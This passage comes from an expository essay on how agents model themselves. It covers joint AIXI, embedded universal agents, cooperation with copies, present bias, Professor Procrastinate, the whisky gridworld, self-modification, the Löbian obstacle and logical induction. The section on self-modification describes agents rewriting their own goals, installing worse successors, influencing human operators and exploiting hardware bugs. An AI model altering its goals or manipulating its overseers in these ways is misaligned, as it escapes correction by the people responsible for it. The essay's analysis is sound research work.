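Self-AIXI's two mixtures are independent, so its actions change its beliefs about which policy it is following but not its beliefs about the world. A more direct way to put an agent inside its own model is to use a single mixture of programs that each produce the whole history, including the actions. Hutter had considered a similar approach in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treating actions as random variables and then conditioning on them.

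Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI. Its actions affect how much it trusts each hypothesis $\nu_i$:

$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi_U(h,a)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the hypothesis's initial weight, $\nu_i(h,a)$ is the probability it gives to the history and the latest action together, and $\xi_U$ is the whole mixture. A hypothesis that gave the action a high probability gains weight, so its predictions about what happens next count for more. Joint AIXI uses these predictions to plan as far ahead as AIXI does.

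Many people had assumed, without proof, that an agent predicting its own actions would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. AIXI's usual mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, but they prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn it if an adversary chooses the actions. For some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the next reward matching the action never settles near 100%, even though every previous reward has matched.

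As in AIXI's usual mixture, the probabilities can add up to less than one. After a certain action, for instance, the mixture might give 0.60 to the correct echo, 0.01 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.39 to the history ending. Normalisation removes the missing part by dividing each probability by their sum:

$$\hat\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi_U(e\mid h,a)}{\sum_{e'}\xi_U(e'\mid h,a)}$$

The correct echo now has a probability of $0.60/0.61$, or about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The echo is one such environment, so the original mixture's fault must be that it repeatedly assigns too much probability to the history ending at the next step, not that it predicts the wrong reward. If missing probability stands for death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed, the original mixture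 repeatedly overestimates the agent's chance of dying.

An adversarial sequence must be uncomputable, and a sensible agent in the echo environment would have no reason to produce one. It would choose 1 every time, which the mixture could easily learn to predict. But joint AIXI's policy is too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses, so nobody can assume that its actions will form a predictable sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to act well when it chooses its own actions. They also leave open whether normalisation helps in environments with randomness, though they doubt that it does.

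### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also use one mixture for actions and observations, but they choose its hypotheses, called universes, so that the agent can be part of them. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability $\lambda(a\mid h)$ of each action the agent might take, and the probability $\lambda(e\mid h,a)$ of each percept that might follow. The agent averages over all the universes it considers possible to get a mixture $\rho$, which consists of a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ and an environment model $\rho(e\mid h,a)$.

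The agent updates its beliefs twice at each step, once after acting and once after seeing what happens:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

Two robots from the same factory meet in a corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. One robot believes that the factory's robots either keep left 90% of the time or keep right 90% of the time, and it considers these two possibilities equally likely. Its self-model therefore assigns a 50% chance to it going left, and it assigns the same chance to the other robot going left.

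If our robot goes left, the first update raises the probability of the "keep left" universe from 50% to 90%. The chance that the other robot also goes left rises to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, before our robot sees it move. If the other robot then goes left, the second update raises the probability of "keep left" to about 99%. Self-AIXI would learn from its own move only that it tends to go left, and would still give the other robot a 50% chance of going left.

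Meulemans and colleagues measure this link between the agent and the rest of the world by comparing the weight of a universe with the weights of its parts:

$$S=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy in that universe and $\nu$ is everything else. In the corridor, each universe has a weight of one half, as does each policy and each way the other robot might behave. The ratio is 2, so $S$ is one bit. If our robot had also given equal weight to universes in which the two robots had opposite habits, the ratio would be 1 and $S$ would be zero. It would then have learned nothing about the other robot from its own move. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves just like a dualistic one if its beliefs don't link its policy to everything else in this way.

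They also argue that these links are reasonable. Robots built in the same factory often share software, and separate designers may reach similar solutions to the same problem. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give it more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal simplicity prior always contains some links of this kind.

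### When the predictions come true

The mixture has a grain of truth if some constant $c>0$ makes

$$\rho(h)\ge c\,\upsilon(h)$$

for every history $h$, where $\upsilon$ is the universe the agent really lives in. Giving $\upsilon$ itself some weight is enough. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under this condition, the mixture's predictions about the entire future become as accurate as one likes, with probability one. The world doesn't have to repeat itself or stay the same, so the result covers agents that keep learning.

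A related theorem limits the agent's expected total error over its whole life to $-\log w(\upsilon)$, where $w(\upsilon)$ is the weight the agent initially gives the true universe. The error at each step is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits. Because the total is limited, the agent can't keep making errors of the same size forever.

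In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can change the agent's initial beliefs without changing the facts the agent has to learn. Here the agent's policy is one of those facts. Giving the corridor robot different initial beliefs may change what it does, and therefore which universe is the true one. The engineer had the same problem with Self-AIXI's list, but here it applies to a complete universe.

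Meulemans and colleagues solve it with a framework called embedded universal predictive intelligence, or MUPI. Their agents consider every computable universe, giving more weight to simple ones, and also consider universes that contain agents like themselves. One version relies on reflective oracles. Another uses the reflective universal inductor, a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but it is still an idealisation.

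### Learning a self-model and ignoring it

Having a self-model does not mean that an agent plans with it. Meulemans and colleagues describe a full planner that considers every possible policy $\pi$ and picks the one with the highest value under

$$\rho^{\pi}(h)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\rho(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The formula omits the self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ because the policy being evaluated replaces it. In the button game, the full planner computes what would happen if it pressed the button, and finds that going right can earn 10 points. Its self-model might assign only a 30% probability to pressing, but the planner does not use that probability. If the mixture has a grain of truth, the self-model will eventually predict the planner's actions correctly, but the planner still won't use those predictions.

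A one-step planner relies on the same self-model. It chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_\rho(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho(e\mid h,a)}\left[(1-\gamma)\,r(e)+\gamma\,V_\rho(h,a,e)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value $V_\rho$ is what the agent expects if it goes on acting as its self-model predicts. The full planner would have the best achievable value there instead. With a 30% chance of pressing the button, the one-step planner goes left.

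The self-model also predicts how the agent will change. It learns from a record of the agent choosing the better-looking action as its estimates improve, so it can learn to predict that this improvement will continue. Suppose a chess program has been getting steadily better at endgames. It might accept a trade that leads to an endgame it would lose at its present standard, because it predicts that it will play better by the time it gets there. Meulemans and colleagues call this self-learning awareness.

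An agent between these extremes searches $k$ steps ahead and uses its self-model for everything after that. A two-step planner would find the button by itself. As the self-model learns to predict the results of a $k$-step search, another $k$-step search effectively looks $2k$ steps ahead, then $3k$, and so on. Under additional assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent ends up acting as if it planned without limit. MuZero, a family of game-playing programs, similarly trains a network to predict the move that its search will choose.

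A self-model that forecasts later actions is a substitute for planning. An agent with unlimited time to plan can find the best policy without such a model, provided that it will carry out the policy, but an agent that can look only one step ahead needs some way to estimate what it will do afterwards.

An agent can forecast its own behaviour without a separate self-model. Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, has no model of its policy or its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action, using what followed similar actions before, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. That reward depends on what the agent does next, so its predictions contain a forecast of its own behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can get arbitrarily close to optimal with suitable settings if it meets the grain-of-truth condition, which requires its hypotheses to include the true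 distribution of rewards under its own policy.

A self-model can be harder to correct if it is implicit in the reward predictions. Suppose AIQI learns the button game from the records of a robot that never pressed the button. Going right always earned that robot nothing, so AIQI would go left, even though it would have pressed the button after going right. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way when learning from another agent's history, in cases where AIXI would succeed. AIXI can use the same records to learn about the room and then work out what to do.

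An agent may also use knowledge of itself as evidence about the world, as the corridor robot did. It can do this without predicting its later actions, and vice versa.

| Agent | Uses a forecast of its later actions | Treats its action as evidence about the world |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No |
| Joint AIXI | No | Yes |
| Embedded full planner | No | Yes |
| Embedded one-step planner | Yes | Yes |

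### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Treating one's action as evidence can change which action is best, even for a full planner. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects

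$$V(\text{cooperate})=3p,\qquad V(\text{defect})=p+5(1-p)=5-4p$$

so it cooperates when $3p>5-4p$, which means when $p$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%. Against an exact copy of itself, with the same information, $p$ is 1. It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Self-AIXI would defect against its copy even if it predicted its own choice perfectly. Its mixture of environments doesn't change when it acts, so it would expect the same behaviour from the copy whether it cooperated or defected. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* classifies an agent with action values of this kind as a one-step causal decision theorist. An accurate self-model is therefore not enough for cooperation, because the agent's beliefs about itself must also affect its beliefs about the other player.

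Meulemans and colleagues show how agents could acquire such beliefs by playing. Two agents who don't know they are identical play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has reason to fear retaliation. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. With the payoffs used here (3, 2, 1 and 0), an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

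At first both defect. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from the pool would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent did too. A copy is certain to match the agent, but an independent player would have done so only with probability $m_k$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If $\alpha$ is 10% and $m_k$ halves with every round, this reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round and never defect again. If half the policies in the pool instead defected forever in such a game, matching defections would be weak evidence, and the agents would reach cooperation only if they started with an $\alpha$ above one third. Below that, they would defect forever, and nothing they experienced would contradict their beliefs.

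### Causal and evidential reasoning

A causal decision theorist objects that none of this gives the agent a reason to cooperate, because nothing the agent does can affect the copy's choice. Defecting earns the agent more whatever the copy does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Meulemans and colleagues accept that, within each of their universes, neither player's choice influences the other's in the same round. A causal version of their agent would update its beliefs about universes only on what it observes, not on what it does.

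Evidential reasoning can also seem to favour actions that would be good news even when they do nothing to improve the outcome. People who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but that is a poor reason to stay away. Evidential decision theorists usually answer that a patient who already knows her symptoms learns nothing more about her health from her decision to go. This answer less clearly applies to the agent in the dilemma, because it may learn what its copy will choose only by choosing.

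The reply to the causal objection is that the agent can't change its choice while the copy's stays the same, because both run the same program on the same input. The agent would get 5 points if it defected while the copy cooperated, but the program would have to give two different answers for that to happen. Two copies that reason causally get 1 point each, and two that reason evidentially get 3 each. A causal decision theorist can answer that the evidential pair were lucky to face opponents that cooperate, and that either would have scored more by defecting against the same opponent.

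Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. Neither reason should persuade a causal decision theorist, who agrees that mutual cooperation would be better and denies only that the agent can bring it about. A stronger argument is that the mixed outcome is impossible, but this applies fully only to exact copies. If $p$ is 80% because two players had similar training, the mixed outcome is possible, and the case for holding the other player's choice fixed is harder to dismiss.

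The evidential agent also gets little evidence about actions it rarely takes. Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have a nonzero probability, which prevents the division by zero that arises in the problem of the two bills. But once the two copies have cooperated for a long time, each is almost certain that it will cooperate again, so its estimate of what would follow if it defected depends on universes it considers very unlikely. As long as both keep cooperating, neither will find out whether that estimate is right.

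## Planning around one's future self

Buying a plane ticket is worth the money only if the buyer later boards the plane. Someone who is nervous about flying may intend to board when she books and still turn back at the airport. She can take only the first step of her plan today, so the plan relies on a prediction that she will choose to take the second, though she may not notice that she is making one.

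Suppose that an action brings a reward $r$ now and leads to a later situation $h'$. A naive planner assumes that its future self will carry out today's plan, and a sophisticated planner predicts what that self will really do. They value the action at

$$r+V^{\text{plan}}(h')\qquad\text{and}\qquad r+V^{\text{actual}}(h')$$

respectively. The two values are equal for an agent that always does what it planned. They come apart if the agent will want something different later, if it will be less competent, or if it will have replaced its own program.

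### The report and the four films

Economists have mostly studied agents whose preferences shift over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film if she does. The films get better each week, so the value of the film she misses rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same reward at work whenever she writes it.

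A planner who weighs every week equally writes the report on the first Saturday and takes a loss of 3. The other two planners are biased towards the present and, at any moment, count later losses at half their size.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | How later costs look | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, 4, 6.5 | Waits, expecting to write on Saturday 2 | Waits, knowing that she will write on Saturday 2 |
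| 2 | 5 | 4, 6.5 | Waits, expecting to write on Saturday 3 | Writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Waits | Would have waited |
| 4 | 13 | None | Has to write | Would have had to write |

The naive planner makes a sensible plan every week and then drops it, so she misses the best film. The sophisticated planner works backwards from the third Saturday. She knows she would put the report off then, because missing a film worth 8 that day would seem worse than missing one worth 13 a week later, which she would discount to 6.5. So if she waits on the second Saturday, she will end up missing the film worth 13, which she also discounts to 6.5 that day. Writing the report on the second Saturday means missing a film worth only 5, so she will write it then. On the first Saturday she can safely see the mediocre film, because missing a film worth 5 the next week seems like a loss of only 2.5.

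Both planners have the same preferences and the same information about the films. They differ only in what they believe about themselves, and the naive planner's mistake raises her cost from 5 to 13.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the unpleasant part of a task comes immediately, even a tiny bias towards the present can severely harm a naive planner, but not a sophisticated one. Suppose that later effort looks 5% smaller than it is, and that a task takes 4% more effort every week. Next week's effort then always looks about 1% smaller than today's, so the naive planner always waits. After a year, the task takes nearly eight times as much effort. A sophisticated planner would do it by the second week, because she could see that a longer delay would add more effort than it seemed to save.

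### When foresight makes things worse

A more accurate self-model can also lead to a worse result. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's next example, the same person has a coupon for one of the four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. A planner without the bias waits for the last film. The naive planner plans to do the same, but on the third Saturday she sees the film worth 8, because she then values next week's film at only 6.5.

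The sophisticated planner foresees this. On the second Saturday, she would take the film worth 5, because waiting would lead to the film worth 8, which would look like 4. She knows this on the first Saturday, so she expects waiting to lead to the film worth 5, which looks like 2.5, and she uses her coupon on the mediocre film. Her predictions are all correct, but she ends up with the worst film of the four. The naive planner did better because she overestimated her patience, which gave her a reason to wait.

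Sophistication can even make someone with a bias towards the present act too early. Suppose a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, when she has a whole day for it. Writing it means missing sport on television, which is worth 3 to her on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best overall, with a net value of 10. But she knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net value of 5, so she writes it on Friday, for a net value of 9.

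In all of these examples, the sophisticated planner acts at least as early as the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this is always true in their model. People may not always follow this pattern. In an experiment that classified participants into the two types and gave them a tedious task to do on one of three dates, the sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones. The experimenters suggest that habit formation may explain this.

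### Binding oneself or planning around oneself

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already explained that someone might abandon a plan even if nothing unexpected happened, because the weight she gives to a date depends on how far away it is. On the first Saturday, the biased planner gives the second and third Saturdays the same weight, one half. A week later, the second Saturday is the present and has a weight of one, while the third still has a weight of one half. Her ranking of the two can therefore change just because a week has passed.

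Strotz proved that this can't happen if the weight of a date $d$ weeks away is

$$\lambda(d)=k^{d}$$

for some constant $k$. With $k=0.9$, for example, each week always counts for 90% of the week before it, however close the two weeks are. Any other pattern of weights can lead to broken plans. Strotz saw no reason why people should be born with this particular one, and thought that parents and society taught them to behave as if they had it.

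Strotz described two strategies for someone who knows that she will break her plans. One is precommitment, which means removing the later options or penalizing them. Strotz opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release, and admits that he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, though this meant giving up interest he could have used. The person with the coupon could give it to a friend until the fourth Saturday. She would want to do this despite her bias, because she values 13 in three weeks at 6.5 today, and the film showing today at only 3. A naive planner doesn't see the need for such a device.

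The other strategy, consistent planning, is to choose the best of the plans she will actually follow. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated planner does this. It costs nothing and requires no friend, but the chosen plan may be a poor one, as in the coupon example. Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

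It is unclear whose interests these strategies serve. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", who may disagree about what is best. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from the point of view of someone who weighs every week equally. That seems natural when the problem is weakness of will, but it is still a choice about which self to favour.

### Professor Procrastinate

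Philosophers disagree about whether a person ought to plan around her own likely failings. The usual example is from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. The professor is able to write the comments, but if he agreed to, he wouldn't write them. If he agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If he agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job.

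Actualists think he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists think he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action he could take. They object that actualism excuses people from duties because they have bad characters. Baker's *Knowing Yourself* gives the example of Bob, a tennis player who is so angry after losing a match that he would punch his opponent if he went to shake hands. Leaving without a handshake is rude, and it seems odd that a tendency to violence could justify rudeness. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one, even though he could easily kill nobody.

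Possibilism also has an absurd result, since a person who follows its advice may knowingly bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate's friends would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists answer that good advice need not be true. If lives depend on a child turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, we should tell him to turn left.

Jackson and Pargetter think the answer depends on which options we compare. If the options are just agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline, but if they are complete courses of action, he ought to agree and then write the comments. He can't do both, but he can still do everything he ought, as they argue in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). If he agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that he would agree and not write them, so he would have had no duty to decline.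 Critics object that this leaves open which of the two obligations he should act on. The philosopher Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate, practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this sense, what she ought to do now may be something wrong that stops her from doing something worse later.

Both sides accept the prediction that Procrastinate won't write the comments. They disagree about whether it changes his duty, so their dispute gives a planner no reason to ignore the prediction. If all that matters is the student's career, Procrastinate should decline. But possibilists are right to be suspicious of how he reached the prediction. Baker considers it inauthentic to treat one's own will as a foreign object. A related practical worry is that Procrastinate might predict failure from his record without asking whether a firm decision today would change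 anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith's 1978 essay also proposed that a person is able now to do something later only if they would do it if they now wanted to. If a sincere decision today would get Procrastinate to write the comments, he can plan on writing them. If he would put them off whatever he decided today, he should plan around himself as he would around an unreliable colleague. A good self-model should therefore predict what he would do later for each decision he might make now, not just make a single prediction based on his past.

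### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes a small test of this kind of foresight for learning programs. The agent moves through a grid towards gold worth 50 points and loses 1 point for each step. On the way there is a glass of whisky worth 5 points. After the agent drinks it, 90% of its moves are random, so it usually takes much longer to reach the gold.

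Suppose the direct route through the whisky takes five steps, the route around it takes seven, and an agent that gets drunk needs sixty. Going around earns $50-7=43$ points. An agent that drank and still walked straight to the gold would earn $50+5-5=50$, but a drunk agent actually earns $50+5-60=-5$.

Whether a learner drinks depends on how it estimates the value of being drunk. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update their estimates after each move. If the move earned a reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, they adjust the value of that move towards

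$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{and}\qquad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

respectively, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent goes on to do something else. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. Q-learning therefore values the drunken state as if the agent would walk straight to the gold from there, and drinks. Sarsa's estimate includes the stumbling, so it learns to go around. Leike and colleagues found this difference when they trained two versions of the same learning program, one with each method.

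Q-learning makes this mistake because it treats the random moves as the agent's own exploration, which it ignores when it values a state. If the whisky had made the floor slippery instead, so that the agent chose its moves correctly but often slid the wrong way, the consequences would have been the same. But Q-learning would have treated the slipping as part of the environment and avoided the whisky.

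This early result came from a toy world where the learner could get drunk and start again thousands of times. Sarsa doesn't predict the effects of a drink it has never tried. An agent that could permanently damage itself would need to predict the damage.

### Choosing one's own successor

An agent that can rewrite its own program chooses what its future self will be like. Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent would avoid changing its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Tom Everitt and colleagues examined this claim formally in 2016. In their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will use next at each step.

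They found that whether an agent changes its own goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the shopping program could replace its goal of a full cupboard with one that any cupboard satisfies. If it judges each future by the goal it will have then, it should make the change, because it will be perfectly satisfied with an empty cupboard. If it judges by its present goal but ignores how the change would affect its later orders, it rates changing and not changing equally, and might do either. In this second case, the program is naive in the same way as the person with the report.

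The safe version judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how its new program will behave. Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent of this kind. It may still rewrite itself, but its later policies will be as good as its original one.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only nearly rational. They considered an agent whose choices always come within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the most it can hope for is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At step $t$, its expected loss from having modified itself can be as large as

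$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With discount factor $\gamma$, an agent at the start counts a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ as a loss of only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. It can therefore accept any successor whose faults reduce the discounted value by less than $\varepsilon$, however bad those faults will seem when they occur.

With $\gamma=0.9$, for instance, the maximum value is 10, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is 1% of that. Suppose the agent could install a successor that will work perfectly for 44 steps and earn nothing from then on. Everything after step 44 is worth at most $10\times0.9^{44}\approx0.097$ today, so installing this successor counts as nearly optimal. But on step 45, the agent has lost everything it could still have earned. An agent that makes equally large errors but can't modify itself would still be losing no more than 0.1.

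Tětek and colleagues compared this with three other imperfections, in agents that choose perfectly given what they know. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give the following upper limits on the loss.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss, as a share of the maximum value | Does self-modification make it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 1% of the maximum value | 1% at first, 100% by step 45 | Yes, exponentially |
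| Slightly wrong goal | 0.01 in the value of each step | 2% | No |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 0.01 in probabilities | About 17% | No |
| Too much discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | About 87% | No |

The last limit is high because an impatient agent can prefer a very poor future. With a discount factor of 0.9, seven steps of full reward followed by nothing are worth slightly more than seven steps of nothing followed by full reward forever. With a factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. But the agent would make this mistake whether or not it could modify itself. An agent with slightly wrong knowledge that always chooses the action it believes is best has no reason to install a successor that it considers worse, so its errors don't build up.

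These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human operator corrects it. The growing loss also matters only to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake, since the agent never loses more than $\varepsilon$ by its own discounted standard. But a designer might well have added the discounting just to make planning easier, and would then be unhappy with the result.

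Tětek and colleagues doubt that learning how unreliable its choices are would necessarily protect the agent in their model, because its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could think more accurately about its own limitations than about everything else would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Trusting a better reasoner

Even an agent that makes no mistakes has trouble approving a successor if it demands proof. It can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because a smarter successor is meant to find good actions that the agent can't find itself. A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her without knowing how. If she could predict all of the grandmaster's moves, she could play equally well. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist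 Vernor Vinge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when its formal system proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. To approve the successor in general, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe, so it would have to find every proof itself before it could trust the successor's proofs.

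The agent can approve a successor that uses a suitably weaker system, because it can prove that the weaker system is reliable. That successor can then approve only agents that use a still weaker system, so each generation trusts fewer arguments than the last. An agent that only wants to keep running faces the same problem, because its future self is also a successor.

Giving the agent more trust in itself can be just as bad. Suppose it has to press a button eventually, and will wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If it trusts its successors' proofs, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the button will be pressed, so today's version waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. The naive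 planner had a last Saturday on which to write the report, but this agent has no deadline.

*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, avoids the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. For example, it might give a 10% chance that the millionth digit of pi is a 7, and later move to nearly 0% or 100%. Its probabilities must be good enough that no reasonably fast betting strategy could make unlimited money against it while risking only a limited amount.

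Such a program comes to trust its future beliefs. If $P_n(\phi)$ is the probability it gives to a statement $\phi$ on day $n$, and $m$ is a later day, then roughly

$$P_n\big(\phi\mid P_m(\phi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

for large $n$. On the supposition that it will later be more than 90% sure about the digit, it is already at least about 90% sure. It doesn't need to know which way its opinion will move, or to do the later calculation now. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold in place of "greater than $p$". The blurring matters, because a sharp threshold would let someone construct a statement that was true exactly when the program gave it a low probability.

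The theorem supports trust in a later self's beliefs, which is only part of what an agent needs to delegate to that self. It covers a program that keeps running the same procedure with more time, and it holds only in the long run. Someone could be quite sure that she will know more about her health next year and still doubt that she will go to the gym. Similarly, a logical inductor can be confident in its later opinions without any guarantee that an agent using them will still have the same goals.

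### Correct distrust

A model from 2026 shows that an agent can get stuck even if all its future selves share its goals. The model treats the agent at each time as a separate player that knows what the earlier players did and makes the best choice given its beliefs about what the later ones will do. Unlike in the examples of the report and the coupon, no player is biased towards the present.

Suppose the agent can earn 0, 1 or 2 points each day, and discounts later points by a factor of 0.9 per day. It follows the rule "earn 1 if I have earned 1 every day so far, and otherwise earn 0 forever". Today's player believes, correctly, that later players will follow this rule. Earning 1 today is then worth $1+0.9+0.81+\cdots=10$ points, while earning 2 is worth only 2, because later players will then earn 0. So today's player earns 1, and so does every later player. If they had all earned 2, the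 discounted total would have been 20.

The agent's self-model is already accurate, so improving it wouldn't help. Each player is right to distrust its successors. People can fall into similar patterns. Someone might work late every night because he doesn't believe he would work hard the next day if he went to bed early, and being tired the next day gives him no reason to change his mind. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes willpower as a bargain between a person's successive selves, in which each success makes the next easier to predict and each failure gives the person a reason to stop trying.

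The trap in the numerical example depends on a threat that the later players would have no reason to carry out. If one player did earn 2, the next would get nothing by following the rule and earning 0, but could get 2 points by ignoring it. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring each player to choose well after any history, including histories that should never occur. Applying that requirement here removes this particular trap. But the 2026 model's developer is reluctant to exclude every such threat, since people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them.

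The proposed solution is an identity that all of the agent's successive selves respect. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she thinks of herself as someone who doesn't drink, without working out how one lapse would affect her later predictions about herself. A self-model of this kind both guides and predicts her choices, and each self can rely on the others to follow it without modelling their beliefs. It is still a conjecture that agents with a shared identity would coordinate this way. A bad identity could also keep an agent from changing, since "someone who can't be trusted with 2 points" would be fully consistent with the rule in the example.

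## How a self-model goes out of date, and what that costs

A bad self-image may stop an agent from changing. It is more common for an agent to change while its self-model stays the same.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to the top of a hill. It can take a ramp, which it climbs in 4 minutes if its wheels grip. If they slip, it has to back down and go round, and the trip takes 20 minutes. The flat road round the hill always takes 8. If the robot climbs the ramp with probability $p$, a trip by the ramp takes on average

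$$4p+20(1-p)=20-16p$$

minutes, so the ramp is the better choice as long as $p$ is above 75%. When the robot is new, it succeeds 95% of the time and averages 4.8 minutes. Its self-model contains the figure of 95%, which is correct.

### Ways an agent changes

| Cause | What happens to the robot | Likely error in the old self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and damage | Its tyres lose their tread | Too high |
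| Learning | It discovers that a run-up helps | Too low |
| Edits by others | A technician limits the motor to save the battery | Either |
| New tools | Its owner fits snow chains, or a trailer | Either |
| Copying | The company installs its software on a heavier robot | Either |
| The self-model's own effect | It accepts heavier loads because it trusts its climbing | Too high |

An agent can also rewrite itself by choice, as in the previous section, or change itself in less obvious ways. Tětek and colleagues mention influencing the human operator and exploiting bugs or the physical limits of the hardware. They add that for an embedded agent, which has no clear boundary, it is unclear what counts as self-modification.

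When the robot is copied, the original's self-model stays accurate, but the copy starts work with memories of trips that a lighter machine made.

The hardest of these changes to keep up with is the one the self-model itself causes. Suppose the robot takes a full load if its recorded success rate on the ramp is at least 90%, and half a load otherwise. It climbs the ramp 80% of the time with a full load and 95% of the time with half. If the record is 95%, the robot takes full loads, so its true rate is 80%. If it corrects the record to 80%, it takes half loads, and its true rate is 95% again. No single figure can be right, however quickly the robot updates it. Separate figures for full and half loads would solve the problem, because neither depends on which load the robot chooses.

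### Staleness loss

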